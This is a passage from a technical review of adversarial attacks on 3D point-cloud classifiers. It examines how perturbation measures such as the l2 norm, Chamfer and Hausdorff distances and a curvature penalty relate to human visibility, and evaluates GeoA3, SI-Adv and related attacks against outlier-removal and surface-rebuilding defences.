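If two points on opposite sides of the sphere trade places, each moves a distance of 2, so the l2 norm of the change is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83. That is more than nine times the average norm of 0.3032 in Xiang and colleagues' attack, yet the shape does not change. Swapping a black pixel with a white one does change an image.

Swaps are useless to an attacker, since PointNet's output does not depend on the order of the points. But they show that a large norm does not have to mean a visible change. New samples of the same surface show this even more clearly. If two people each scatter 1,024 points at random over the sphere and compare their lists line by line, the l2 norm of the difference is about 45. (The squared distance between two random points on the sphere averages 2, and √(1,024 × 2) is about 45.)

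The Chamfer and Hausdorff distances avoid this mistake by comparing each point with the nearest point of the other cloud. Both are zero for the swap but not for the two random samples, because the points of one sample fall between the points of the other. The squared distance from a point of one sample to the nearest point of the other averages about 0.004.

### One long move or a thousand short ones

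The norm can also be small when the change is obvious. A perturbation with Xiang and colleagues' average norm of 0.3032 could move every point on the sphere by 0.0095, about a twelfth of the gap between neighbours, which would make the surface very slightly uneven. It could also move a single point by 0.30, nearly three times that gap, and create a spike almost a third as long as the sphere's radius.

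| Measure | Every point moves 0.0095 | One point moves 0.30 outwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| l2 norm | 0.3032 | 0.3032 |
| Number of points moved | 1,024 | 1 |
| Chamfer distance, one direction | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |
| Chamfer distance, both directions added | 0.00018 | 0.00010 |
| Squared Hausdorff distance | 0.00009 | 0.092 |

Xiang and colleagues' one-way Chamfer distance is the same for both changes. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2019) adds the average distance in the other direction. This doubles the result for the even change, because every original point is now 0.0095 from its nearest match. For the spike, it adds only 0.0123 / 1,024, or 0.00001, because only one original position has lost its point, and the nearest remaining point is 0.11 away. The two-way Chamfer distance is therefore smaller for the spike than for the even change.

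Wen and colleagues recognised this weakness, writing that a few outliers barely affect the Chamfer distance. For example, the two-way Chamfer distance between the two random samples of the same perfect sphere is about 0.008, nearly 80 times that of the spike.

The squared Hausdorff distance is 1,024 times larger for the spike than for the even change, a ratio equal to the number of points. (Without the square, the ratio is 32.) This makes it much better at detecting a single stray point, but it is also large when the same shape is sampled again. With 1,024 random points, at least one usually lands in a large gap between the points of the other sample, which gives a squared distance of about 0.03. A limit loose enough to accept that sample would also accept a spike 0.17 long.

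The spike is more obvious from some directions than others. From a distance, its tip appears outside the sphere's outline in about 64% of viewing directions. In the rest, the tip is in front of or behind the other points, and a still picture made of identical dots would probably hide it. If the sphere makes a full turn about a vertical axis in front of a viewer at the same height, the spike appears beyond the outline at some point in the turn, wherever it is on the sphere.

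### Along the surface or away from it

A point on the sphere that moves sideways by 0.05 ends up only about 0.001 from the surface, while one that moves straight outwards by the same amount ends up 0.05 from it. The l2 norm is the same in both cases. The Chamfer and Hausdorff distances are almost the same too, because the nearest original point is still the one at the old position.

For longer moves, the set distances begin to distinguish sliding along the surface from moving off it. A point that slides 0.10 towards a neighbour ends up only about 0.01 from that neighbour's original position, whereas a point that moves 0.10 outwards is 0.10 from the nearest original point. However far a point slides, it can never be much more than 0.08 from the nearest original point. But most of the points in Xiang and colleagues' attack moved only a tiny fraction of the gap between neighbouring points, and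 at such lengths the set distances are the same for a slide as for an equally long move off the surface.

Wen and colleagues distinguish between adversarial clouds that are new samples of the original surface, samples of a deformed surface, and mixtures of the two. If a cloud is only a new sample, a defender can undo the attack by sampling the surface again. A person looking at such a cloud would see the same object with its dots in slightly different places, unless the points had moved far enough to leave a bare patch.

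Most of the early attacks' power came from deforming the shape, since projecting the moved points back onto the surface made Liu and colleagues' attack much less successful. Sliding points along the surface is harder to see, but an attacker who minimises the l2 norm has no reason to prefer it, because the norm is the same for moves of equal length in any direction.

### Why the attacks move a few points far

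PointNet's max pooling favours concentrated changes. An attacker can raise a feature's maximum by moving a single point, but lowering it requires moving every point whose value is above the target. If three points have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, moving one of them can raise the maximum to 1.2, but reducing it to 0.5 requires moving two.

Gradient steps add to this effect because they divide the whole change among the points that supply the maxima. Another point can receive part of the change only after the maxima have shifted enough for it to supply one.

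The way points moved in Xiang and colleagues' attack fits this account. If the fifth of the points that moved more than 0.005 had shared the whole norm of 0.3032 equally, each would have moved about 0.021, or about a fifth of the gap between neighbours on the sphere. Their typical result was therefore much less extreme than one point moving 0.30. But a few of these points moved further than the rest, and a person needs to notice only one. Wen and colleagues saw the same tendency when they removed some of the limits from their own attack, which then worked mainly by moving a small share of the points too far.

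Images limit this kind of concentration because no pixel value can change by more than 1. A perturbation with an l2 norm of 3 therefore has to alter at least nine values. In a point cloud, the same norm could put a single point three radii away from the object. That point changes the object's outline, whereas even a pixel that goes from black to white is only a speck in the image.

Image attacks can produce visible specks, as Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack did, but the usual l∞ limit prevents them. Some of the problem in 3D therefore came from using the l2 norm, not from lp-norms in general. A separate limit for each point would have ruled out the long spikes.

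### PASS on a list of coordinates

The PASS score of Rozsa and colleagues cannot replace the l2 norm here, because a bare point cloud has no pixel grid or brightness values. Stored as a table, the cloud has 1,024 rows and three columns, which is too narrow for the 11 × 11 window that PASS uses. A narrower window would fit, but it would group points by their order in the file, not their position on the object, so shuffling the rows would change the score of an identical shape.

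The natural 3D counterpart of the alignment stage is to rotate and shift one point cloud until it fits the other as closely as possible. This would correctly ignore a change in the object's position. The second stage is harder to carry over because it compares brightness, and the average of the x coordinates in part of a chair gives that part's location, not how light or dark it looks.

Comparing pictures of both clouds is reasonable, since people also see a point cloud only as a picture on a screen, but the result would depend on the viewpoint, the size of the dots and any shading the software adds. A spike pointing straight at the viewer could disappear from the comparison.

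Even from a good viewpoint, the score could be badly wrong. Suppose a picture of 600 × 600 pixels shows a sphere 400 pixels across, with each point drawn as a black dot of 3 × 3 pixels on a white background. SSIM, the similarity index inside PASS, averages scores from 348,100 window positions. Moving one dot affects at most 338 of them, 169 around each of its old and new positions. If all 338 scored 0 and the others scored 1, the average would still be 0.999.

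Suppose instead that every point moves by 0.0095 in a random direction. Each dot shifts by up to about two pixels, which changes tens of thousands of windows. No homography can undo so many separate shifts, so the PASS score would fall much further than it did for the spike, even though the change is barely noticeable. The two-way Chamfer distance also rated this change as worse. Scoring only the worst window would detect the spike, but it would also penalise the tiny shifts, because a small dot that moves by two pixels no longer covers most of its original pixels.

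### What hides noise in a photograph

Wen and colleagues also call both lp-norms and PASS "less relevant" for point clouds, but for a different reason, arguing that people see images and 3D shapes differently. In a photograph, the noise that an attack adds varies rapidly from pixel to pixel and has no meaningful pattern. Textures in the original picture, such as fur, leaves or bricks, overwhelm the noise, so people do not notice it. This effect is called visual masking.

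A bare point cloud has no texture or shading. According to Wen and colleagues, people instead judge its shape mainly from the depth of the points and from the boundary contours, the lines between the object and the background. A stray point makes the boundary look spiky and attracts attention.

Masking only partly explains why people miss small changes to images. It is weak in a clear sky or on a plain wall, but changes of one brightness step are usually too faint to notice even there. Masking matters more at larger limits such as 8/255, which may be one reason people notice changes under the same limit more easily in some images than in others.

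Point clouds also provide some masking. If the points lie at random on the surface, their irregular spacing can hide small bumps. It can also hide small shifts along the surface, because one random arrangement of dots looks much like another. On the sphere, about 140 of the 1,024 points appear within 0.0095 of the outline in any one view, and they form a ragged edge, so an outward or inward shift of 0.0095 would be hard to notice. But a point at the end of a long spike has no other points around to hide it.

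Animals and armies face a similar problem when they try to conceal an outline. *Fechner, information, and shape perception* (Lappin, Norman and Phillips, 2011), a review of research on how people see surfaces, describes two methods: matching the background, and adding strong markings that create misleading contours. The markings can work even when they make the animal contrast more with its surroundings. Both methods use colour or brightness, so an attacker who can change only the positions of points can use neither.

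### What the perception experiments measured

Wen and colleagues support the second half of their argument with psychophysics, the experimental study of how physical differences affect what people perceive. They write that contours are the most important cue to surface shape, and that shading, texture and motion improve people's judgements only slightly. Lappin and colleagues say nearly the same in their review, and both papers cite the same two experiments.

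*Shape constancy in pictorial relief* (Koenderink, Van Doorn and colleagues, 1996) measured the depth that three people saw in pictures of one smooth object. The pictures included a black silhouette, a line drawing and photographs under different lighting. The silhouette conveyed much of the basic shape, and the line drawing gave a well-developed impression of depth. Shading added only small local details.

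This supports the importance of contours, but changing the lighting in the experiment also significantly altered the shape people saw. In a companion study, *Perturbation study of shading in pictures*, the same researchers moved the light from the front to each of four sides and found systematic differences. People use shading when it is available, even if they can manage without it.

In the second experiment, from *Aging preserves the ability to perceive 3D object shape* (Norman, Bartholomew and Burton, 2008), younger and older adults saw pairs of smooth objects resembling water-worn rocks and judged whether the two shapes were the same. The objects appeared either as silhouettes or with texture and shading. One object in each matching pair had been turned by 5, 25 or 45 degrees, so even identical shapes had different outlines. Participants therefore had to ignore outline differences caused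 only by the rotation, which is almost the opposite of looking for a small fault in a shape that should be identical.

Motion can help people recognize shapes substantially, so the claim that it adds little is wrong as a general rule. In a later study with a similar purpose, *Perceiving Object Shape from Specular Highlight Deformation, Boundary Contour Deformation*, Norman, Phillips and colleagues (2016) asked 30 adults to match an object on a screen to one of 12 plastic bell peppers on a table. People did about as well with silhouettes as with textured objects, which again suggests that contours are important. But performance was 93.5% higher when the objects moved (this figure also includes a group who handled the peppers without seeing them). With eight artificial shapes and 27 participants, the improvement was 34.6%.

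Motion probably matters even more for a bare cloud. In a still picture of identical dots, the front and back of the object overlap, and the viewer can hardly tell which dots are nearer. When the cloud turns, near and far dots move in different directions across the screen. So Wen and colleagues' claim that people read a cloud through the depth of its points depends on the display showing that depth through motion, colour, shading or a separate image for each eye.

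None of these experiments tested whether people notice a misplaced point. Another experiment in Lappin and colleagues' review comes closer. People adjusted the 3D positions of target points until they lay on a flat or spherical surface. When people saw depth through a separate image for each eye, their settings typically varied by 12 arcseconds for the flat surface and 15 for the sphere, measured as differences in the images. When they saw it through motion, the settings varied by 19 and 20. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and 15 arcseconds correspond to less than a tenth of a millimetre at a distance of one metre. People can evidently judge very precisely whether a point lies on a smooth surface if they can see depth and know which point to look at.

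People are also sensitive to small changes in an outline. When researchers added regular waves to a circle, people could detect waves about 0.35% of the radius high. On the unit sphere, that is 0.0035, so a spike of 0.30 is more than 80 times as high. This threshold does not apply directly to a point cloud, because the experiment used continuous circles, not outlines made of scattered dots. But it suggests that people miss a shift of 0.0095 because the dots make the outline ragged, not because the shift is too small for human vision.

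The shape of a spike also matters. Lappin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to represent silhouettes of potatoes with ten dots each, and put the dots mainly where the outline curved most sharply. A spike adds a very sharp bend at its tip and an inward bend on each side of its base. Other research suggests that people use inward bends to divide an object into parts, so a viewer might see the spike as an extra part instead of a slight irregularity.

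Wen and colleagues also cite an article about art, which reports that gallery visitors preferred gently curved shapes to sharply pointed ones. This is weak support, because preferring a shape does not show that people are better at noticing it.

### Recognising an object and noticing a fault

*Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* (Fu, Kellman and Lu, 2026) tested people on point clouds from ModelNet40, the same kind of data that the attacks used. Participants saw each rotating object for three seconds and chose among ten categories. The 55 participants who saw upright objects remained accurate even with very few points, identifying 86.4% of the objects correctly with about 205 of the 1,024 points. DGCNN, one of the networks that Xiang and colleagues had tested, got only 48.6% right at that density.

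In further experiments, Fu and colleagues found that disrupting the local geometry of the clouds had little effect on people's accuracy, but scrambling the arrangement of an object's parts reduced it significantly. People therefore seem to name objects by their overall structure rather than fine surface details. Fu and colleagues also describe earlier work on flat silhouettes, in which tiny serrations along the outline reduced image networks' accuracy to below chance but did not disrupt human classification.

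These results show that people can still name an object when its surface is damaged, so such damage is label-preserving. They don't show that it is non-suspicious or indistinguishable, because participants only had to name the object. The results therefore don't contradict Wen and colleagues.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of Wen and colleagues' argument. Outlines are a strong cue to shape, people can detect very small departures from a smooth curve or surface, and an attacker has few ways to hide a point that lies well outside a bare cloud. The experiments do not show how far a point in a ModelNet40 cloud can move before people notice. That distance probably depends on how dense the points are and whether the cloud is still or turning.

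### A limit on every point

A tight limit on how far each point can move would prevent long spikes, but spikes are not the only problem. With a limit of 0.0095, no point on the sphere could move more than a twelfth of the distance to its neighbours. This kind of limit is the closest 3D equivalent of the l∞ limit for images, and if it is small enough, no combination of moves is visible.

At larger limits, the arrangement matters again. If every point on the sphere moves outwards by 0.0095, the sphere stays smooth and grows by about 1%, a change that the usual scaling to a ball of radius 1 would remove completely. If half the points instead move inwards by the same distance, so that neighbours mostly go in opposite directions, the sphere becomes bumpy. Every point moves 0.0095 in both cases, so the l2 norm, the per-point maximum, the Chamfer distance and the Hausdorff distance are the same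 for both changes.

Neighbouring points in the bumpy sphere can differ in height by 0.019 over a distance of 0.11, which tilts the surface between them by about 10 degrees. The tilt grows quickly with the limit:

| Limit on each point | Number of points | Gap between neighbours | Largest tilt between opposite moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0095 | 1,024 | 0.11 | 10° |
| 0.03 | 1,024 | 0.11 | 28° |
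| 0.11 | 1,024 | 0.11 | 63° |
| 0.0095 | 10,000 | 0.035 | 28° |

The third row corresponds to Liu and colleagues' per-point clipping, which prevents isolated points far from the object but still permits a very rough surface. The last row shows that a fixed limit becomes less strict as the cloud gets denser. With 10,000 points, neighbours are closer together, so small moves of the same size produce much steeper bumps.

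An earlier attack by Tsai and colleagues penalised both the Chamfer distance and large gaps between neighbouring points. Wen and colleagues found that its results still had rugged surfaces, which they considered easy for people to identify.

Whether people see this roughness depends heavily on how the cloud is displayed. As bare dots, the sphere with tilts of 10 degrees might look the same as the original, especially in a still picture. The bumps become much more obvious if software fits a surface through the points and shades it. The brightness of an ideal matt surface depends on the angle between the surface and the light. Where the light falls at 45 degrees, the smooth sphere has 71% of its maximum brightness, but a patch tilted 10 degrees towards the light has 82% and one tilted 10 degrees away has 57%. In an 8-bit picture, these patches differ from the smooth sphere by roughly 30 brightness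 steps, nearly four times the usual limit of 8 steps (8/255) for an attack on an image.

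## GeoA3 and the use of surface shape in place of the norm

The l2 norm, the Chamfer distance and the Hausdorff distance can be the same for a sphere that grows smoothly and one that becomes bumpy. GeoA3 (Geometry-Aware Adversarial Attack), which Wen and colleagues published in 2019 and revised in 2020, distinguishes the two by estimating how sharply the surface bends around each point and penalising any change in that estimate.

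### An earlier penalty on gaps

Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, used a simpler method to avoid stray points. They kept the Carlini-Wagner margin loss but replaced the norm with two penalties. The first is the one-way Chamfer distance. The second uses the average squared distance from each point to its nearest neighbours in the altered cloud, and counts only points whose average exceeds a threshold. Outlier-removal filters use nearly the same quantity, so an attack that keeps the second penalty low leaves them few points to remove.

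GeoA3 worked well in its own paper's tests on PointNet++. With random target classes, 61% of attempts succeeded after each shape was rebuilt as a solid surface and new points were picked close to the altered ones. With outlier removal added, the success rate was between 43% and 69%, depending on the filter's settings.

The penalty does little to prevent bumps, however. On a flat sheet with 0.11 between neighbouring points, raising and lowering alternate points by 0.0095 makes each gap only 1.5% longer. This may explain the rugged surfaces that Wen and colleagues noticed.

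### What GeoA3 minimises

For an original cloud x, an altered cloud x′ and a target class t, GeoA3 solves

minimise −log(probability of t) + β · [ Chamfer(x, x′) + 0.1 · Hausdorff(x, x′) + Curvature(x, x′) ].

GeoA3 measures the Chamfer distance in both directions, but the Hausdorff distance only from the altered cloud to the original. As in the Carlini-Wagner attack, a ten-round search finds a good value for the constant β.

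The first term is cross-entropy, which Carlini and Wagner had rejected because it led to larger changes. Unlike their margin loss, it keeps falling after the target class scores highest, so GeoA3 continues to raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong class. Wen and colleagues wanted this extra confidence so that the error would survive a defence, and relied on the three geometric terms to keep the change small.

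### Estimating curvature from neighbours

A point cloud has no surface, only points, so the attack has to estimate the bending from each point's neighbours. It first needs the normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface. For a point p with nearest neighbours q (16 of them in most of the experiments), it computes the 3 × 3 matrix

C = sum over all q of (q − p)(q − p)ᵀ.

The eigenvectors of C are three perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalues give the spread of the neighbours along each. Neighbours on a surface spread out along it but hardly at all perpendicular to it, so the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is the normal n. On a flat horizontal patch, for example, all the neighbours are at the same height as p, so the vertical spread is zero and n is (0, 0, 1).

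The curvature estimate is

curv(p) = average over all q of |(q − p) · n| / ‖q − p‖₂.

Each term is the sine of the angle between the tangent plane (the plane that touches the surface at p) and the line from p to a neighbour. On the flat patch, every line lies in the plane, so curv(p) is 0. On a sphere of radius r, a neighbour at distance d contributes d/(2r), which is 0.055 when r = 1 and d = 0.11.

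Now suppose that p rises 0.30 above the flat patch to form a spike. Each of the four nearest neighbours, 0.11 away to the side, contributes

0.30 / √(0.11² + 0.30²) = 0.94.

The other twelve are further to the side and contribute less, which brings the average on a square grid to 0.85. No term can exceed 1, so a spike ten times as long would have almost the same value.

Finally, the attack matches each point of the altered cloud with the nearest original point, squares the difference between their curvature estimates, and averages the squares over the cloud. The comparison with the original is needed because real objects have edges. The rim of a table has a high curvature estimate before any attack, so a penalty on curvature itself would favour rounding it off. To save time, the attack reuses the original normals for the altered cloud, so it also penalises a patch that tilts but stays flat.

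The next table shows the three penalties for changes to a flat sheet of 1,024 points spaced 0.11 apart on a square grid. Each change has an l2 norm of about 0.30.

| Change to the sheet | Chamfer | 0.1 × Hausdorff | Curvature | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every point rises by 0.0095 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Neighbours alternately rise and sink by 0.0095 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0.0038 | 0.0040 |
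| One point rises by 0.30 | 0.0001 | 0.0090 | 0.0007 | 0.0098 |

The smooth shift receives almost no penalty. The penalty is about 20 times as large for the bumps and about 50 times as large for the spike. The curvature term accounts for nearly all of the penalty for the bumps, and the Hausdorff distance accounts for nearly all of the penalty for the spike.

The estimate depends on the distance to the neighbours, so it changes with the density of the cloud. Wen and colleagues allowed for this by using 32 neighbours for clouds of 2,048 points and 64 for clouds of 4,096, and their results hardly changed. *Topo-ADV* (2026) includes a similar curvature term in an attack based on PGD.

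### Success after outlier removal

Wen and colleagues compared GeoA3 with three earlier attacks on PointNet, using 25 shapes from each of the ten ModelNet40 classes that Xiang and colleagues used. Every attack reached its target class on every shape without a defence. They then used outlier removal to delete a fixed share of the points. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still reached the target after this removal, and a regularity score for the altered clouds, where lower means smoother.

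| Attack | 1% deleted | 5% deleted | 20% deleted | Regularity score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiang and colleagues | 1.42% | 0.98% | 0.49% | 0.1772 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.63% | 0.36% | 0.04% | 0.1658 |
| Tsai and colleagues | 23.84% | 14.50% | 8.12% | 0.1602 |
| GeoA3 | 83.47% | 52.61% | 11.71% | 0.0968 |

Deleting 1% of the 1,024 points, or about ten points, stopped almost all of the attacks by Xiang and by Liu. In Xiang's case, the reason may be the narrow lead that the margin loss produces. Wen and colleagues tested this by swapping the losses. With 1% of the points deleted, Xiang's attack with cross-entropy still succeeded only 3.21% of the time, whereas GeoA3 with the margin loss succeeded 78.62% of the time. The geometric terms therefore explain most of the difference at 1%. The loss matters more when the filter deletes 20% of the points, where GeoA3's success rate falls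 from 11.71% to 4.44% without cross-entropy.

In later tests on PointNet, GeoA3 again survived outlier removal better than Xiang's attack, but its lead over the attack by Tsai and colleagues is less certain. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* reran all three as untargeted attacks. After outlier removal on PointNet, GeoA3 succeeded on 47.98% of shapes, Tsai's attack on 32.03% and Xiang's on 13.33%. On each of the other five networks, Tsai's attack did better than GeoA3, for example by 72.57% to 47.51% on PointNet++. This disagrees with Wen and colleagues, who had reported similar results on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. The two papers used different types of attack and different filter settings, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

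Stronger defences also do better against GeoA3. IF-Defense, which restores the surface using a learned model of clean shapes, reduced the attack's success rate on PointNet to 13.65% in the same rerun.

### What each term contributes

Wen and colleagues removed the geometric terms one at a time and repeated the test.

| Version of GeoA3 | 1% deleted | 5% deleted | 10% deleted | Regularity score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
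| All three terms | 83.47% | 52.61% | 31.58% | 0.0968 |
| Without Chamfer distance | 82.17% | 50.08% | 30.24% | 0.1020 |
| Without Hausdorff distance | 24.51% | 11.68% | 6.60% | 0.1588 |
| Without curvature | 53.85% | 14.88% | 5.57% | 0.1055 |

The Chamfer distance is almost unnecessary. Without the Hausdorff distance, the attack moves a few points too far, and the filter easily finds them. The curvature term matters slightly more than the Hausdorff distance once the filter deletes 10% of the points. Wen and colleagues explain that the curvature term spreads the change more evenly over the surface, so deleting the most isolated points no longer removes most of the attack.

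### The regularity score

The score in these tables is

R(x′) is the maximum, over all points p in x′, of the average distance from p's neighbours to the tangent plane at p.

Wen and colleagues based the score on fairness, a term from computer graphics for surfaces with as little bending as possible. The distance from q to the tangent plane is |(q − p) · n|, which is the numerator of the curvature estimate. GeoA3 is therefore scored on nearly the same quantity that it limits during the attack, while none of the three rival methods had a term for it. A lower score shows that the optimisation worked, but it is not independent evidence that the changes are less visible to people.

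The ablation slightly weakens this objection. Removing the curvature term raises the score only to 0.1055, still far below the scores of the rival attacks, while removing the Hausdorff distance raises it to 0.1588. Because the score is a maximum over all points, one stray point can determine it, and a cloud that is slightly rough everywhere may still get a low score. An attack in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021) reached 0.0671 with no curvature term.

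The formula also scores long spikes too low, because it calculates the tangent plane from the altered cloud. Relative to the tip of a long spike, the neighbours spread out more vertically than sideways, so the estimated plane turns upright. On the flat sheet above, a spike of 0.13 would score about 0.13, but a spike of 0.30 would score only about 0.11. The curvature term avoids this problem by using the original normals.

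GeoA3 does less well on other measures of curvature. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* reports that, on PointNet, GeoA3 had a lower curvature value than Xiang's attack (0.0044 against 0.0051), but its values were slightly higher on PointNet++ and DGCNN.

### The study with viewers

Wen and colleagues also recruited 128 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each trial, a participant saw still pictures of an original cloud and two altered versions, one made by Xiang's method and one by GeoA3, and chose the one that looked more like the original. The altered versions appeared in random order, and both had fooled PointNet. Each participant could do at most 30 trials. Participants chose GeoA3's version in 82.06% of the 1,500 trials.

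This is good evidence that GeoA3's changes are less visible than Xiang's, and direct evidence against the l2 norm as a measure of visibility in 3D. *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* reports an average l2 norm on PointNet of 0.4385 for GeoA3 and 0.3032 for Xiang's attack. If the shapes in the study were typical, people usually preferred the change with the larger norm.

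The study can't show that GeoA3's changes are invisible, because people had to choose between two altered clouds in every trial. If they never noticed GeoA3's changes, noticed Xiang's in 64% of trials and guessed in the rest, they would choose GeoA3 in 64% of trials plus half of the other 36%, or 82%. The result would also be 82% if they saw obvious damage in both clouds every time and thought Xiang's was worse in 82% of the pairs.

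A test of whether changes are invisible must show people unaltered clouds as well as altered ones. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022), which studies attacks that plant altered shapes in a network's training data, ran a small test of this kind. Twenty people saw a random mixture of clean and altered clouds and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that someone had modified them. If the altered clouds get the same ratings as the clean ones, people probably can't tell them apart. *SCOOTER* does the same for photographs and adds attention checks, so that careless answers don't make the changes seem less noticeable than they are.

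Participants also saw only still pictures, which can hide a spike. The study compared only the complete GeoA3 with Xiang's attack. The Hausdorff distance is the main term preventing long spikes, so a version without the curvature term might have beaten Xiang's attack by a similar margin. The study therefore supports the combination of terms, but it doesn't show that people respond to curvature.

*Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* shows some of the hardest cases for GeoA3, including an airplane, a bed and a chair, and calls the damage "easily noticeable by humans". A rival team selected these examples and made this judgement, but the curvature term probably does miss the fault described, an uneven distribution of points. When a point slides across a flat patch, its neighbours stay in the tangent plane and the curvature estimate remains 0. Points can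 therefore bunch together in one place and leave a gap in another with little effect on the curvature term.

### Deforming the surface itself

Sliding also makes an attack fragile, because a defender can undo it by sampling the surface again. Tsai and colleagues' attack on PointNet++ reached a random target class in 72% of attempts, averaged over six kinds of object. They then rebuilt each altered cloud as a surface and took new points from it. The attack still succeeded 61% of the time when the new points were as close as possible to the altered ones, but only 7% of the time when they were chosen at random. Most of the loss came from the random sampling, so the attack must have depended heavily on the exact positions of the points.

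Wen and colleagues designed a second version of GeoA3 to change the surface itself. It differs from the first in two ways. It has a fourth penalty, for uneven spacing, which draws a small ball around each point and compares the number of points inside, and the gaps between them, with the values for an even distribution. It also corrects the altered cloud after every step. For each altered point p′, it finds the nearest original point p and keeps only the part of the move that is perpendicular to the surface:

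p″ = p + n · ( n · (p′ − p) ).

If the surface is horizontal and a point has moved by (0.03, 0.02, 0.04), Wen's correction leaves (0, 0, 0.04), so the surface can bulge or sink but the points can't slide along it. The projection that Liu and colleagues used would instead leave (0.03, 0.02, 0).

Wen and colleagues tested this version on all the ModelNet40 test shapes that the network had classified correctly, with 10,000 points and a random target class for each shape. They altered each cloud, rebuilt a surface from it with the program Points2Surf, sampled new points from that surface and gave them to the network. The table shows how often the network still returned the target class.

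| Network | Tsai and colleagues | GeoA3, surface version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet | 14.78% | 19.65% |
| PointNet++ | 6.24% | 11.20% |
| DGCNN | 4.17% | 8.24% |

On all three networks, GeoA3 did better than Tsai's attack, but even on PointNet about four in five of its attacks failed. Wen and colleagues called it only a small step towards the goal. On PointNet, the two attacks had nearly the same regularity scores after rebuilding, at 0.1017 for GeoA3 and 0.1031 for Tsai's.

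Rebuilding the surface may cause part of the failure. In *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared altered clouds with the surfaces rebuilt from them. Changes that looked small in the cloud became heavy noise on the surface, which destroyed much of the attack's effect. When they moved the corners of the surface's triangles directly, without any rebuilding, they succeeded on 90.23% of shapes against PointNet. This is not a controlled comparison with GeoA3's 19.65%, because they took that figure from the original paper and used different versions of the shapes for their own attack.

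*Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) shows surfaces rebuilt from the output of GeoA3 and Tsai's attack, and describes "dense irregular deformations" on both. These deformations fit the earlier calculation for the shaded, bumpy sphere. The viewers in Wen's study saw only dots, so their preference for GeoA3 may not extend to solid objects.

### Printed objects

Wen and colleagues 3D-printed 15 of the rebuilt surfaces and scanned the objects back into point clouds, and 11 of the scans still fooled PointNet. They had chosen all 15 from attacks that had survived rebuilding and resampling, so the 11 in 15 measures only the loss from printing and scanning. If the 15 were typical of those successes, the whole process would work for about 14% of shapes (11/15 of 19.65%).

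Tsai and colleagues had printed ten objects, and seven fooled PointNet++. The failures were mostly complex objects, for which the scanner lost many points, and hollow ones such as cups and bowls, whose inner surfaces it could not fully capture. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with 12 of 15 objects, also chosen from attacks that had already worked on the computer. With so few objects, the differences between 7 in 10, 11 in 15 and 12 in 15 could easily be due to chance.

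## Later attacks that follow the surface, and how they measure visibility

GeoA3 penalises stray points and changes in curvature, but its main version lets every point move in any direction. From 2022, several teams restricted how points could move. SI-Adv, the point-to-surface method and Topo-ADV are designed to keep each point on the original surface, while HiT-ADV and CageAttack change the surface but make neighbouring points move together. In Wen and colleagues' terms, sliding points along the surface produces a new sample of it, while moving neighbours together produces a deformed surface.

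### Sliding points in the tangent plane

In SI-Adv, the attack that Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, introduced, each point can move only within its tangent plane. Liu and colleagues had earlier projected points onto the triangles of the CAD model, which an attacker may not have. SI-Adv needs only the cloud, because it estimates the plane at each point from the point's neighbours, as GeoA3 does. It then removes the part of the gradient g that points along the normal n:

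g′ = g − n · ( n · g ).

If the surface is horizontal and the gradient at a point is (0.3, 0.4, 1.2), SI-Adv keeps (0.3, 0.4, 0). The length of this vector, 0.5, is the point's sensitivity, the fastest rate at which moving the point along the surface can change the loss. The full gradient has a length of 1.3, so keeping the point on the surface reduces the maximum rate by more than half.

SI-Adv takes 50 steps, re-estimates the planes at every step and keeps each coordinate within 0.16 of its original value. On ModelNet40, the untargeted attack fooled PointNet on 99.8% of shapes, DGCNN on 99.9% and CurveNet, a newer network, on all of them. On ShapeNet Part, which has 16,881 shapes in 16 classes, its success rate was between 90.9% and 95.2%.

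Huang and colleagues measured visibility with the l2 norm, the Chamfer distance and the Hausdorff distance. On PointNet, the average Chamfer distance was a third lower than for Xiang's attack, but the Hausdorff distance was almost the same (0.0204 against 0.0211). The most displaced points were therefore about as far from the original cloud as in Xiang's attack.

A tangent plane touches a curved surface at only one point, so a point that slides far along the plane leaves the surface. On a sphere of radius 1, a point that moves 0.16 in its original tangent plane ends up 0.013 above the surface. Points near an edge can end up farther away. A point on a box that starts 0.02 from an edge and slides 0.16 straight towards it, for example, ends up 0.14 beyond the box. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem at edges and corners, where the estimated normal is also less accurate, and suggest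 taking smaller steps.

Another version of the attack is for attackers who can see only a network's output scores. It ranks the points by their sensitivity on a substitute network, then moves one point at a time and keeps each move that lowers the score of the correct class. The ranking is useful because networks tend to be sensitive to the same points: among four networks, the most sensitive 30% of points overlapped by 75.8% on average between any two. This version fooled PointNet++ on 95.8% of shapes with an average of 417 queries. But each move was 0.32 long, and a move of that length tangent to a unit sphere would leave a point 0.05 above the surface.

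### Pulling points back to the surface

Tang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field*, argue that people notice a point mainly because it has left the surface, not because it has moved. They cite a paper on removing noise from point clouds for this claim and did not test it on viewers. They say they are the first to argue this, although Liu's projection and SI-Adv rest on much the same idea.

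Their attack uses a denoising network, which learns from noisy clouds how to return points to the surface. At any position in space, the network gives a direction u towards the surface. The attack starts each step with the direction d that an iterated gradient attack would take, and changes it to

d + 0.5 · ‖p′ − p‖₂ · u,

where p is the point's original position and p′ its current one. The pull grows with the distance the point has already moved.

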